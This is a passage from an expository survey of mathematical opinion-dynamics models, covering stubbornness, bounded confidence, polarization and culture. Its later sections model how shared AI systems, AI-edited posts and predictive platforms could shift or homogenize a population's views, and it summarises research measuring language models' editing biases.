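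Stubbornness now delays agreement instead of preventing it. With θ at 0.9 for all three, the gap would shrink by only about 5% per discussion. Stubbornness also affects what people agree on. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (Razaq and Altafini, 2025) gives a formula in which each person's influence is proportional to their influence under plain averaging multiplied by θ/(1 − θ). If Carla's θ is 0.8 and the others' is 0.5, her share of the influence rises from 0.25 to 0.57, and the group agrees on 0.69 instead of 0.45.

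*Achieving consensus in multilateral international negotiations* (Bernardo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of model to the 295 United Nations climate meetings that preceded the Paris Agreement, from 2001 to 2015. It treats each meeting as one discussion and sets a country's stubbornness according to how often it spoke. In 1,000 simulations with random shocks to countries' positions, the parties always came close to consensus within the 15 years. Agreement took longer when countries were more stubborn on average.

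This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The numbers in the simulations did not represent countries' actual positions on any climate question, the main version drew the influence weights at random, and records of who spoke covered only 63% of the meetings. The researchers also ruled out total stubbornness because they expected diplomats to give some way. With that assumption and a plenary meeting every year, the model without shocks must eventually converge, so the informative result is that 15 years of such meetings could be enough.

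People's willingness to compromise may depend on how the last discussion went. *Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) models a series of discussions that each end with a vote, whose result is the median of the final views. People whose views are within a certain distance of the result (the acceptance threshold) are only partly stubborn in the next discussion, while those further away refuse to move at all. Although people can switch back and forth between the two attitudes, the researchers prove that their views always settle if the network stays fixed and everyone can influence everyone.

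Consensus is certain if the threshold is at least half the distance between the most extreme starting views. No lower threshold guarantees it. For example, if half the people start at 0 and half at 1, the median is 0.5, and with any threshold below 0.5 everybody finds that median unacceptable and nobody ever moves. Ann, Ben and Carla would reach consensus with a threshold of 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.3, Ann and Carla would never give way, and the three would end at 0, 0.5 and 1.

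Refusing to compromise can also increase a person's influence. In another example from Wang and colleagues, five people listen equally to one another, four starting at 0 and one at 1, and those willing to compromise have a stubbornness of 0.1. Without votes, they would eventually agree on 0.2. With votes, the dissenter finds the first result unacceptable and holds firm, and the other four move to 0.64 during the next discussion. If that is close enough for the dissenter to start compromising, the group agrees on 5/7, or about 0.71. The dissenter's starting view then has more than three times the influence it would have had without votes.

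### Where the anchors of values come from

For values, much depends on what people's anchors are and whether they change. Proskurnikov and Tempo interpret an anchor either as the result of conditions that shaped a person before the discussion began, such as upbringing, or as the influence of a continuing outside source, such as the media. A religious text or a constitution can also be such a source, since people can reread the same words after any number of conversations.

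A person whose anchor never changes can prevail without being wholly stubborn. Suppose Ann and Ben reset their anchors after each discussion, while Carla, whose stubbornness is still 0.5, takes hers from a text that always puts her at 1. Carla compromises in every discussion, but only Ann and Ben carry their concessions into the next one, so all three end up at 1. An AI system with fixed views could have the same effect if enough people kept returning to it. If Ann also has a permanent anchor, at 0, then Ann, Ben and Carla settle at 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83. A society with no permanent anchors can reach a consensus that depends on its history. If there is one, everyone the anchor can influence converges on it, and if there are two or more incompatible ones, disagreement is permanent.

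Anchors can move. People can keep a text but change what they take it to mean, institutions amend their rules, and parents pass on values they have partly revised since their own childhood. The effect then depends on how fast the anchors move. Suppose the three friends hold one long discussion a year, after which each person's anchor moves only 3% of the way towards the view they ended with. The gap then shrinks by 1% a year and takes 69 years to halve.

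Over a few years, a society whose anchors slowly change would look almost the same as one whose anchors never move. In both, Ann and Carla are 0.67 apart after the first discussion. Four years later, they are still 0.67 apart if their anchors are fixed, and 0.64 apart if their anchors change. A difference that small would easily disappear in the noise of people's answers, so surveys that find adults' values mostly settled over short periods cannot show whether disagreement will last.

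## Models in which people ignore or reject distant views

Bounded confidence models add the assumption that people ignore views too far from their own. This can help explain how people who start out spread evenly across a scale form groups, which averaging and stubbornness do not readily explain. Each person has a confidence bound, ε, which is the largest difference of view at which they still listen to someone.

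Hegselmann and Krause explored the best-known version in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002). In each round, each person moves to the plain average of their own view and all others within ε of it. The influence matrix now changes from round to round, because people's views determine whom they listen to.

Suppose five people start at 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.

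| Round | Views with ε = 0.2 | Views with ε = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1 |
| 1 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 |
| 2 | no change | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 |
| 3 | no change | 0.33, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.67 |
| 4 | no change | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

When the bound ε is 0.2, the person in the middle hears nobody else, and the group ends in three clusters. When ε is 0.46, the person at 0.1 hears the one at 0.5 and moves towards the middle, and the person at 0 follows. The outcome changes abruptly at ε = 0.4, the distance from 0.1 to 0.5. Bounds from 0.1 to just below 0.4 give three clusters, and bounds of 0.4 or more give consensus.

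### How a chain of listeners breaks

The Hegselmann–Krause process always stops after a finite number of rounds, and any two final views are either equal or more than ε apart, as *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) recounts. Kurz (2025), in *Equivalent bounded confidence processes*, gives an upper limit of 4n(n² + 1) rounds for n people, which is 520 for five people, but also shows that five people never need more than seven.

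People reach consensus if and only if the gap between neighbouring views never exceeds ε. Once a gap exceeds ε, it never closes, because the people on each side average only views from their own side. Gaps that all start within ε can still grow beyond it. For example, four people at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 with ε = 1/3 agree on 0.5 after five rounds. If a second person starts at 0, the group splits permanently, even though that view was already present. The person at 1/3 moves to 1/4 in the first round, while the person at 2/3 stays put. This widens the gap between them to 0.42, and the group ends with three people at 0.16 and two at 0.75.

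Hegselmann and Krause explain how such breaks produce camps in larger populations. People at the ends of the scale hear views only from the side nearer the middle, so they move inwards and bunch up with those they meet. People from the thinly populated areas around these bunches then move towards them, including some from the centre, until the centre empties and the chain breaks there. In one set of runs with 625 people and the same random starting views, 38 views survived with ε at 0.01, two camps at 0.15, and one view at 0.25.

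Hegarty and Wedin (2014), in *The Hegselmann-Krause dynamics for equally spaced agents*, calculate exactly how many groups form when people's starting views are evenly spaced at a distance of ε, the largest difference at which people still influence each other. Three people break off at each end after every five rounds, until fewer than six remain in the middle. Five people therefore reach consensus, six split into two groups of three, and a hundred end in 32 groups of three and one of four.

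### When people meet in pairs

In 2000, Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues proposed a version in which two randomly chosen people meet at each step. If their views differ by no more than ε, each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other's view, where μ is at most 1/2. Otherwise, both keep their views.

Chance can now decide whether people reach consensus. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla stand at 0, 0.3 and 0.7, ε is 0.52, and two people who compromise both move to the midpoint between them. If Ann and Ben meet first, both move to 0.15, which is too far from Carla for either to compromise with her again. If Ben and Carla meet first, both move to 0.5, which is still close enough to Ann, and all three eventually agree on 1/3. They therefore reach consensus half the time. *The Bounded Confidence Model Of Opinion Dynamics* (2010) proves that a random process of this kind settles into clusters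 with probability 1, but that the probability of ending with a single cluster can be strictly between 0 and 1.

Larger populations are more predictable. If starting views are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the Deffuant model has a consensus threshold of 1/2, above which an infinitely large population always ends in complete agreement. Starnini and colleagues report that simulations first suggested this value and mathematical analysis later confirmed it.

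The consensus threshold in the Hegselmann–Krause model depends on how many people each person can hear. Fortunato, in *On the Consensus Threshold for the Opinion Dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann*, simulated the model on several kinds of network and found a threshold of about 0.2 when everyone can hear everyone. The threshold was 1/2 on networks where people keep only a few contacts however large the population grows. Fortunato conjectured that these are the only two possible values. The difference makes sense because someone with an opinion near 0 and few contacts may hear nobody whose opinion is within ε of their own while the rest gather at 0.5. They can then rejoin the others only if ε is at least 1/2.

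One of Fortunato's networks behaves differently. It is a star, in which one person is linked to everyone and the others are linked only to that person. If the central person updates first, the probability of consensus rises gradually from 0 at ε = 1/2 to 1 at ε = 2/3, even in very large populations. Between these values, the outcome depends on the central person's starting opinion.

*Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models* (Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz, 2016) gives a rule of thumb that the number of groups below the threshold is roughly 1/(2ε). The rule predicts ten groups for ε = 0.05, but the paper's Hegselmann–Krause simulations typically ended with about eight.

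### When more openness prevents agreement

*Bounded Confidence Revisited* (Hegselmann, 2023) reports cases in which a consensus breaks down when ε, the maximum distance at which people still take another view into account, increases. It calls the transitions "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". Hegselmann and Krause's first simulations had suggested that people always come closer to consensus when they listen to a wider range of views.

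Widening the bound ε can turn agreement into a split, as a case with six people shows. They start at 0, 0, 0.15, 0.32, 0.6 and 0.88. With ε at 0.30, they all agree on 0.31 after six rounds. With ε at 0.33, they split into four people at 0.14 and two at 0.67. The person at 0.32 initially links the lower and upper groups, but the wider bound lets that person also hear the two people at 0. Their influence pulls the person down to 0.21, out of reach of the person at 0.6.

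This sensitivity makes the model hard to apply to measured opinions. Kurz considers four people whose views are roughly 2, 3, 4 and 5, each known to within 0.1, with a confidence bound between 0.9 and 1.1. They could end up in one, two, three or four groups. Kurz adds that having more people or more precise measurements can narrow the possibilities. But a survey on a scale from 0 to 10 measures each person's view much less precisely than to within 0.1, and it doesn't measure the confidence bound.

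### What noise does to the groups

In the example with ε at 0.2, small disturbances can shift the groups at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 but don't change how many there are. If an event moves the middle person to 0.55, that person stays there, and there are still three groups.

Repeated disturbances can remove the groups altogether. In *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, Su, Chen and Hong (2015) add a small random push to everyone's view in every round. The pushes are independent, can go either way, and never exceed ε/2. From any starting views, everyone comes within ε of everyone else after a finite time, with probability 1, and stays there. The proof has two steps:

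- In any round there is some chance, however small, that everyone in the lower half gets a push upwards and everyone in the upper half a push downwards. Given unlimited time, a long enough run of such rounds is certain to occur, and it brings everyone within ε.
- Once everyone is within ε, they all hear the same views and compute the same average. The next pushes can move two people at most ε/2 each in opposite directions, so nobody can escape.

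Su and colleagues call this quasi-consensus. In one simulation, 20 people with ε = 0.2 formed three groups without noise and one group with noise of up to 0.02.

The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes, and the time grows with the size of the groups. In the five-person example, if everyone gets a random push of 0.02 up or down in each round, the groups drift, and two of them should come close enough to influence each other after about a hundred rounds. If each group had a million members, their pushes would almost cancel out, and the same drift would take tens of millions of rounds, so the split would be permanent in practice.

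Su and colleagues prove that once a population under noise reaches near-consensus, people's views stay close together but wander over the whole scale, reaching both 0 and 1 again and again. Stronger noise prevents lasting agreement. For ε up to 1/3, if noise sometimes pushes views by more than ε/2 in each direction, people never stay within ε of one another permanently.

Rare exceptions to the bound also turn lasting groups into consensus. In simulations by Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues, a 0.001 chance of taking a view outside the bound into account was enough to do this. The original model's answer to Abelson's puzzle therefore relies on the implausible assumption that people never listen to distant views.

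Another kind of randomness preserves the groups. In simulations with 1,000 people, each person had a 10% chance in every round of switching to a random view. This could represent newcomers replacing employees who leave an organization. Groups lost members but also gained them, because people who switched soon joined a nearby group. The groups persisted even when people occasionally listened beyond their bound, and they formed even when everyone started with the same view, 0.5. When the chance of switching rose to 50%, social influence was too weak to hold the groups together.

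Whether fragmentation lasts therefore depends on the kind of disturbance a society experiences. Without noise, fragmentation is a final state that depends on the society's history. Under small, continual disturbances, it eventually gives way to near-consensus, though this may take an extremely long time. If newcomers with unrelated views steadily replace existing members, fragmentation is stable, and the population returns to it even from full agreement. Generational replacement somewhat resembles this last case, but children often start out with values close to their parents', while newcomers in the simulations could start with any views.

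### When people move away from each other

In the models described so far, only noise can increase the distance between the most extreme views. Other models let people reject a view as well as ignore it. Experiments can test whether people really do move away from views they dislike.

Wander Jager and Frédéric Amblard added rejection of distant views to the Deffuant model in 2005. Two people who meet move closer if their views are similar and further apart if their views are very different. The opinion scale needs fixed ends, or people could move apart forever. Starnini and colleagues report that if every difference too large for attraction causes repulsion, the population can only reach consensus or split into two uniform camps. Three groups cannot last, because people in the middle would keep moving whenever they met someone from either side.

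Whether people reject a view can also depend on who holds it. In 2013 the engineer Claudio Altafini studied signed networks, in which links are either friendly or hostile. In his model, views run from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral. People move towards their friends' views and towards the opposite of their opponents' views.

Suppose Ann and Ben are friends, and both are hostile to Carla, who is hostile to them. Each gives half their weight to their own view and a quarter to each of the others. Their views start at 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, all on the same side of neutral. Ann and Ben end at 0.3 and Carla at −0.3. This happens because, if we reverse the sign of Carla's view, the rule becomes plain averaging of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.3, which leads all three to 0.3. Reversing the sign again puts Carla at −0.3.

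This trick works if the network is structurally balanced, meaning that people can be divided into two sides with only friendly links within each side and only hostile links between them. Equivalently, every loop of links contains an even number of hostile ones. If everyone can influence everyone and hostility is mutual, a balanced network with people on both sides ends in two opposed camps equally far from neutral, unless the starting views happen to cancel out. In an unbalanced network, everyone becomes neutral. For example, three people who are all hostile to one another form a loop with three hostile links, so they all end up neutral, which is an implausible prediction about enemies. The model therefore can't produce three or more lasting camps. Even one link of the wrong sign eventually undoes two camps, although this takes very long if the link is weak.

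### When people favour evidence for their own side

People can also move apart without any hostility, if they give more weight to information that supports what they already think. Pranav Dandekar, Ashish Goel and David Lee modelled this tendency, called biased assimilation, in 2013. Let x be a person's view between 0 and 1, s the average of the views they hear, w the weight they give to their own view, and b the strength of their bias. Their next view is

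(w x + xᵇ s) / (w + xᵇ s + (1 − x)ᵇ (1 − s)).

If b is 0, this is ordinary averaging. If b is larger, someone with a high x gives more weight to the support for 1 in what they hear than to the support for 0. Suppose a person at 0.7 with w = 1 hears balanced views (s = 0.5). They move to 0.66 if b is 0.5, stay at 0.7 if b is 1, and move to 0.73 if b is 2. When b is above 1, balanced information makes people more extreme.

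Dandekar and colleagues then consider two equal groups that start at mirror-image positions, such as 0.6 and 0.4. Each person gives h times as much attention to their own group as to the other, where h is greater than 1. The outcome depends on b:

- Below 2/(h + 1), the groups agree on 0.5.
- From 2/(h + 1) up to 1, they settle at two different views between the extremes. At the lower limit itself, the difference vanishes.
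- At 1 or above, one group ends at 1 and the other at 0.

If h is 3, the lower threshold is 0.5. With b at 0.6, groups that start at 0.6 and 0.4 end at about 0.88 and 0.12, so the distance between them almost quadruples.

However, some of these outcomes depend on the symmetry of the starting views. If the groups start at 0.62 and 0.42, with b still at 0.6, the higher group pulls the lower one up, and everybody ends at 1. With b at 1, the two camps survive this change. Michaud and Jansson (2026) find a similar pattern in *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*, which also covers AI systems that tailor messages to their readers. When polarization first becomes possible in their model, it may survive changes in the distance between the groups but collapse if both groups shift in the same direction.

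Exchanging arguments can have a similar effect without any bias. In a model by Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache, described by Starnini and colleagues, a person's view is the average of the arguments they hold, each counting as +1 or −1. Someone with three arguments for a proposal and one against has a view of 0.5. If an equally moderate friend gives them a new argument in favour that replaces the one against, their view moves to 1. When people strongly prefer to talk to those with similar views, a population can go from consensus to two opposed camps.

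### Values with many dimensions

A society's values involve many priorities at once, so a model needs a rule for when two people are too different to influence each other. Kurz notes that bounded confidence extends to several dimensions once we choose a way of measuring distance, but that choice affects who listens to whom. Suppose the confidence threshold ε is 0.2 and two people differ by 0.15 on freedom and by 0.15 on security. They listen to each other if distance is the largest difference on any one priority, but not if it is the straight-line distance, which is about 0.21.

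In Axelrod's 1997 model of culture, each person has a list of features, such as religion or diet, and each feature has several possible traits. People live on a grid and interact with their neighbours. The probability that two neighbours interact equals the share of features on which they already agree. When they interact, one copies a trait from the other on a feature where they differ. The process stops when every pair of neighbours has either all traits in common or none. The population can therefore end up with one shared culture or several separate ones.

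Axelrod found that more possible traits per feature led to more separate cultures, while more features led to fewer. With more features, two neighbours are more likely to have at least one trait in common, which gives them something to start from. If each feature has ten equally likely traits, the chance that they share nothing is 0.9⁵, or 59%, with five features, and 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, with fifteen. This suggests that a society could avoid fragmentation even if its members disagree about most things, as long as any one shared value is enough to keep them talking. If people instead reject anyone who differs on one especially important value, the advantage of having more features disappears.

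Random changes can break down the separation between cultures, much as they can between groups under bounded confidence. If someone at the border between two cultures randomly adopts a trait held by a neighbour on the other side, the two can interact again, and copying may spread across the border.

### Which assumption produces which outcome

| Assumption | Outcome | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
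| People ignore views beyond a bound | Consensus if the bound is wide, usually several groups if it is narrow | Small pushes or rare exceptions eventually merge the groups |
| The same, but people sometimes adopt random new views | Lasting groups if the bound is narrow | Very frequent replacement dissolves them |
| People move away from distant views | Consensus or two camps | A wider range of acceptable views favours consensus |
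| People have fixed friends and opponents | Two camps if the network is balanced, neutrality if it is not | One link of the wrong sign removes the camps |
| People favour evidence for their own side | Consensus, moderate camps or extreme camps, depending on bias and contact | Unequal starting positions can bring everyone to one extreme |
| People copy only those with whom they share something | One culture or many | Random changes can reopen contact |

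Several processes can produce two camps, and more contact between the camps does not always have the same effect. Under bounded confidence, even rare influence across the divide eventually merges them. If people move away from distant views, the same contact keeps the camps apart. Under biased assimilation, the effect depends on the strength of the bias, b. For mirror-image groups with b at 0.6, increasing contact by reducing h from 3 to 2 raises the threshold to 0.67 and lets the groups agree. With b at 1 or above, however, people who have already reached 0 or 1 stay there whatever they hear. An AI system that showed people more opposing views could therefore reduce division in one society and deepen it in another.

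## Models with one AI that many people share

One AI system can talk to millions of people who never meet. The simplest way to add it to an averaging model is as a fixed voice that everyone hears. In each round, people give weight β to the AI's position, a, and divide the remaining 1 − β among themselves as before:

x(t+1) = (1 − β)W x(t) + βa.

The numbers for one fixed AI and for two rival AIs are illustrations calculated from this rule, not taken from a published study.

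### An AI that never changes its position

Suppose nobody is stubborn and the person furthest from the AI is at distance d. In each round, averaging with other people can't increase this maximum distance, and listening to the AI then cuts each person's remaining distance by a share β. After t rounds, nobody is further than (1 − β)ᵗd from the AI, so everyone approaches its position. With β = 0.05, the maximum distance falls by at least half within 14 rounds and by at least nine tenths within 45.

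This result holds for any network, even one with groups that never hear one another. If Ann, Ben and Carla start at 0, 0.4 and 1 and use an AI whose position is 0.8, they come within 0.03 of one another after five rounds, at about 0.53. They then drift upwards together and reach 0.63 after 14 rounds. They might think they had simply persuaded one another, since 95% of the weight in every round goes to people.

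The AI can influence the whole group without reaching everyone directly. If only Ben uses it, all three friends still end at 0.8, but they take about 27 rounds instead of 14 to close half of the distance, because Ben holds half of the influence in the group.

Stubbornness changes the outcome much more. If everyone has the same θ and a permanent anchor, the AI's share in the group's weighted average is (1 − θ)β/(θ + (1 − θ)β). Without the AI, the three friends' average would be 0.45. An AI at 0.8 with β = 0.05 raises it to only 0.47 if θ is 0.5, and to 0.56 if θ is 0.1. But if people treat each compromise as their new anchor, everyone ends at 0.8, just as Ann and Ben ended up agreeing with Carla's unchanging text.

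### Two rival AIs

Now suppose there are two equal groups, and each uses its own AI. One AI is at 0 and the other at 1. People give weight β to their group's AI, and of the weight that they give to people, a share c goes to the other group. If D is the distance between the groups, one round turns it into (1 − β)(1 − 2c)D + β, because contact shrinks the distance and the AIs add to it. The two effects balance at

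D = β/(1 − (1 − β)(1 − 2c)).

With β = 0.05 and c = 0.1, the groups settle near 0.40 and 0.60 whatever their starting views, leaving a lasting gap of about 0.21. Even two groups that both start at 0.5 move apart, which would never happen under plain averaging. The gap shrinks sharply as contact between the groups increases. It is 0.72 if c is 0.01, and 0.05 if people listen equally to both groups.

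When people never switch between rival AIs, as in this example, their views have only one possible endpoint. There can be several if people choose an AI according to their current views. In *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (2022), a platform recommends content from a left-leaning or a right-leaning outlet according to what the person currently thinks, and the population can end in consensus on either side or in persistent disagreement. If the two groups in the example chose their AI in this way, they could stay at 0.40 and 0.60, or they could all end at 0 or all end at 1, depending on where they started.

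### An AI that learns from its users

Developers retrain chatbots on new text, some of which their users wrote after consulting a chatbot. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add such an AI to the French–DeGroot model. Each round has two updates:

a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)Σⱼ αⱼxⱼ(t)

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ)Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + βᵢa(t)

The training weight αⱼ is person j's share of the AI's training data, and these shares sum to 1. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its old output that the AI keeps, so a low ρ means fast updating. The AI starts with no information of its own, and its first output is the average of people's starting views, weighted by αⱼ.

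People still reach consensus if they influence one another as French–DeGroot requires, at least one person uses the AI and nobody relies on it completely. Mathematically, the AI is one more member of the network. People influence its output and it influences their opinions, so there is still only one closed group. The AI's new output also depends partly on its old output, so adding the AI doesn't create a fixed cycle.

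The AI does change whose starting views count. The consensus is

(α + zW)x(0)/(1 + z₁ + … + zₙ), where z = (1 − ρ)α(I − (I − B)W)⁻¹,

and B is a table with everyone's β on its diagonal. The α in the first bracket is what the AI learned from people's original views. The term zW is what people themselves carry forward, including what later training picks up from them. If everyone has the same β, the AI's first output determines a share β/(β + 1 − ρ) of the consensus. With β at 0.05, that share is 5% if ρ is 0.05 and 50% if ρ is 0.95. An AI that rarely updates can therefore have great influence even when people pay it little attention.

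Whether this is good depends on the training data. Applied to the three friends with β at 0.05, the formula gives these results:

| Training data | Consensus with fast updating (ρ = 0.05) | Consensus with slow updating (ρ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 0.451 | 0.458 |
| Carla only | 0.500 | 0.737 |

Without the AI, they would agree on 0.45. The plain average of their starting views is 0.467. Slow updating moves them halfway from 0.45 to that average if the data is balanced, and far past it if the data is only Carla's.

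As under plain averaging, a single nudge has a lasting effect. When ρ is 0.95, if a developer's mistake shifts the AI's output by 0.1 once, the consensus shifts permanently by 0.05. With a fixed AI, the group would return to the AI's position.

### How fast an AI should update

Acemoglu and colleagues focus mainly on accuracy. Like Golub and Jackson, they assume that everyone starts with an independent, unbiased estimate of a true answer. The plain average of these estimates is the best available answer, and the "learning gap" is the distance between that average and the consensus.

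They examine a society with a majority and a minority, where people are more likely to be linked to members of their own group. This alone gives the majority too much influence. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and two people in the same group are ten times as likely to be linked as two people in different groups. A typical member of the majority then gives 1/21 of their weight to the minority, while a typical member of the minority gives 1/6 to the majority. The majority has 78% of the influence, although it is only 67% of the population. As segregation becomes extreme, its influence approaches 80%.

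An AI could correct this if its developers chose the right training weights, but they won't know exactly how segregated the society is or how much each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that reduce the learning gap across a range of segregation levels and for every pattern of reliance. They prove that some range of weights does this when ρ is above a threshold, meaning that the AI updates slowly, and that essentially none does when ρ is below it. An AI that updates quickly learns from views that the segregated network and its own earlier output have already distorted, and then feeds the distortion back.

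A fast AI could fail this demanding test and still make a particular society more accurate, if its developers knew that society well enough to choose weights that help. The proof also covers only strong segregation. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, the range must start where links within a group are more than four times as likely as links between groups, and extend to where they are more than forty times as likely. The paper describes these bounds as sufficient for the result but not necessary.

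Overrepresenting the majority in the training data is harmful at any speed. In the example, if the majority supplies more than 80% of the data, the AI always increases the learning gap, and more segregation widens it further. Overrepresenting the minority has mixed effects. When people rely on the AI only a little, giving the minority more than half of the training weight helps at moderate segregation. It overcorrects when the groups mix freely, because there was little bias to correct. It also fails when they hardly mix, because there is too little contact between them to offset the AI's extra weight on the minority.

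### One AI for everyone or several local ones

The same paper compares a single global AI with several specialized local ones. In its model, each of two groups has first-hand knowledge of only one of two topics, as a town might know its own hospital. The local AI for each topic learns only from the group that knows about it, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that these local AIs improve accuracy on both topics, and that replacing them with one global AI reduces accuracy on at least one. This is because the global AI uses the same training weights for both topics, so giving one group more weight improves accuracy on that group's topic but reduces it on the other.

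This result depends largely on the model's assumptions. People start with an arbitrary belief of 0 on the topic they know nothing about, so anything that gives the informed group more influence brings the consensus closer to the truth. For a question of values, it is often unclear which group would count as informed. For example, religious believers and atheists may each think they understand the value of faith better.

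For values, the learning gap can still measure unequal influence. Relatedly, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that training weights redistribute influence between groups even if nobody intends to discriminate.

### An AI that edits what people write

People can also encounter an AI's leanings in posts that others wrote with its help. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) first measured whether language models alter the opinions in the texts they edit. They gave nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models had to turn an argument into a social media post or improve an existing post, with explicit instructions to preserve its voice and meaning. LinkedIn had a feature for improving posts, which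 it dropped in 2026 after more than two years.

Five automatic classifiers per topic scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The main analysis used up to 200 posts on each side of a topic and left out edits that reversed the author's stance, since a user would be unlikely to publish them. The remaining edits still shifted opinions in consistent directions. When one of Google's Gemma models improved posts on six topics, it moved them towards "in favour" on all but atheism. The other models had broadly similar biases, though the bias was not statistically significant for a few combinations of model and topic.

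Asking a model for its own opinion is an unreliable way to check for this. The correlation between the models' stated opinions and their editing biases was only 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but tended to edit posts against it.

The scores come from classifiers, which might rate livelier writing as stronger support. But when Tsirtsis and colleagues varied the political viewpoint in the models' instructions, the measured bias moved in the expected direction, so the scores don't just reflect livelier writing. The researchers didn't test whether human readers notice the shift or whether users would accept the edits.

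### How a network can enlarge a small bias

To find out what such edits do to a population, Tsirtsis and colleagues insert the AI into the Friedkin–Johnsen model. People still hold their own views x, but others perceive the edited version f(x):

xᵢ(t+1) = θᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − θᵢ)Σⱼ Wᵢⱼf(xⱼ(t)).

In the simplest case, the AI changes a view x to f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν. This moves the view a fraction 1 − m of the way towards ν, the AI's neutral point, which is the only view the AI doesn't change. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, a post at 0.4 reads as 0.46 after the edit. If everyone is partly stubborn, each person's view converges to a single value that doesn't depend on anyone's current view.

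This model is the fixed voice with stubbornness added and 1 − m in place of β. Tsirtsis and colleagues call the AI an "invisible neighbor" of everyone in the network. It can influence even people who would never ask a chatbot for its opinion.

Suppose everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3, the average starting view is 0.4, and contacts influence each other equally. The edit moves the average post by 0.06, which is the one-off bias. In the first round, people take on 0.7 of that, so the average view rises by 0.042. In the next round, they hear views that have already risen, with the edit applied again, and the total reaches 0.066. Later rounds add less and less, and the final shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

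(1 − θ)/(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − m)),

which is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6. The average therefore rises by about 0.095, to 0.495.

With m at 0.8, the network enlarges the bias only if stubbornness (θ) is below 0.44. At θ = 0.05 the final shift is 0.24, but at θ = 0.5 it is 0.05, which is smaller than the one-off bias. Nobody has measured θ for values in a way that would let us choose between these numbers, but if people hold to their values more stubbornly than to their opinions, the effect on values should be smaller.

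Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with editing functions estimated from Gemma's edits. Up to 60% of users always had the AI edit their posts. On abortion, the average view began on the "against" side and would have stayed there without the AI, but it became more favourable as more people used the AI. The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when the two sides were almost equal in size and the AI favoured the smaller one.

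Only the network and the editing functions in these simulations came from data. The researchers made up the users' starting views and stubbornness, and they assumed that adopters publish every edit. The figure of 8.9 is a ratio, so it can be high because the one-off bias was small, and it doesn't measure how far opinion moved. Still, the simulations usefully extend the simple formula, since real edits don't follow a straight line and not everyone uses the tool. Some simulated users' views kept changing after the average had settled.

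### How one instruction changed Grok's explanations

The neutral point ν could be an accident of training or something a platform controls. Tsirtsis and colleagues investigated this with "Explain this post", a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to give readers background on a post. They took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts and ran each through Grok five times using the feature's published instructions. Each answer contained three claims, for a total of 1,170, and another language model classified each claim's stance.

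For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post, 10% opposed it and the rest were neutral. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. In a statistical model that accounted for repeated answers to the same post, Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Only the guideline for Grok to offer "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives significantly increased the bias, and without it the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence that a platform can change the direction of an AI intermediary with a single sentence, although the posts date from 2016 and concern only one issue. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European Union law would probably not prevent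 such biases, because they are unlikely to count as a systemic risk under the AI Act or the Digital Services Act.

Gemma's edits leaned in favour of abortion, and Grok's explanations leaned against it. If people on different platforms read posts through different AIs, the example with two rival AIs fits them better than the one with a single AI whose views are fixed. The models then predict a lasting gap between their views, whose size depends on how much people on different platforms hear from one another.

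### An AI that predicts what people think

An AI can reduce disagreement even if it has no leaning and predicts everyone's views perfectly. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, model a platform that predicts each user's opinion and recommends content to match. Every cycle has three steps:

- People start from a mixture of their original view, with weight 1 − β, and the platform's prediction for them, with weight β.
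- They discuss the issue as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and this mixture is their anchor.
- The platform observes the views they end with and uses them as its next predictions.

Wu and colleagues prove that the variance of people's final views falls as β rises, and that even stubborn people approach consensus as β approaches 1. The variance proof assumes everyone has the same number of contacts, in which case the platform leaves the average view unchanged. The consensus result holds for any connected network in which everyone is partly stubborn.

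The three friends illustrate why. With a stubbornness of 0.5, a long discussion leaves Ann's and Carla's views two thirds as far apart as their anchors. If their views are G apart after one discussion, their next anchors are (1 − β) + βG apart, because their original views were 1 apart. The gap stops changing when G equals two thirds of (1 − β) + βG.

| Reliance on the prediction (β) | Lasting gap between Ann and Carla |
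|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 |

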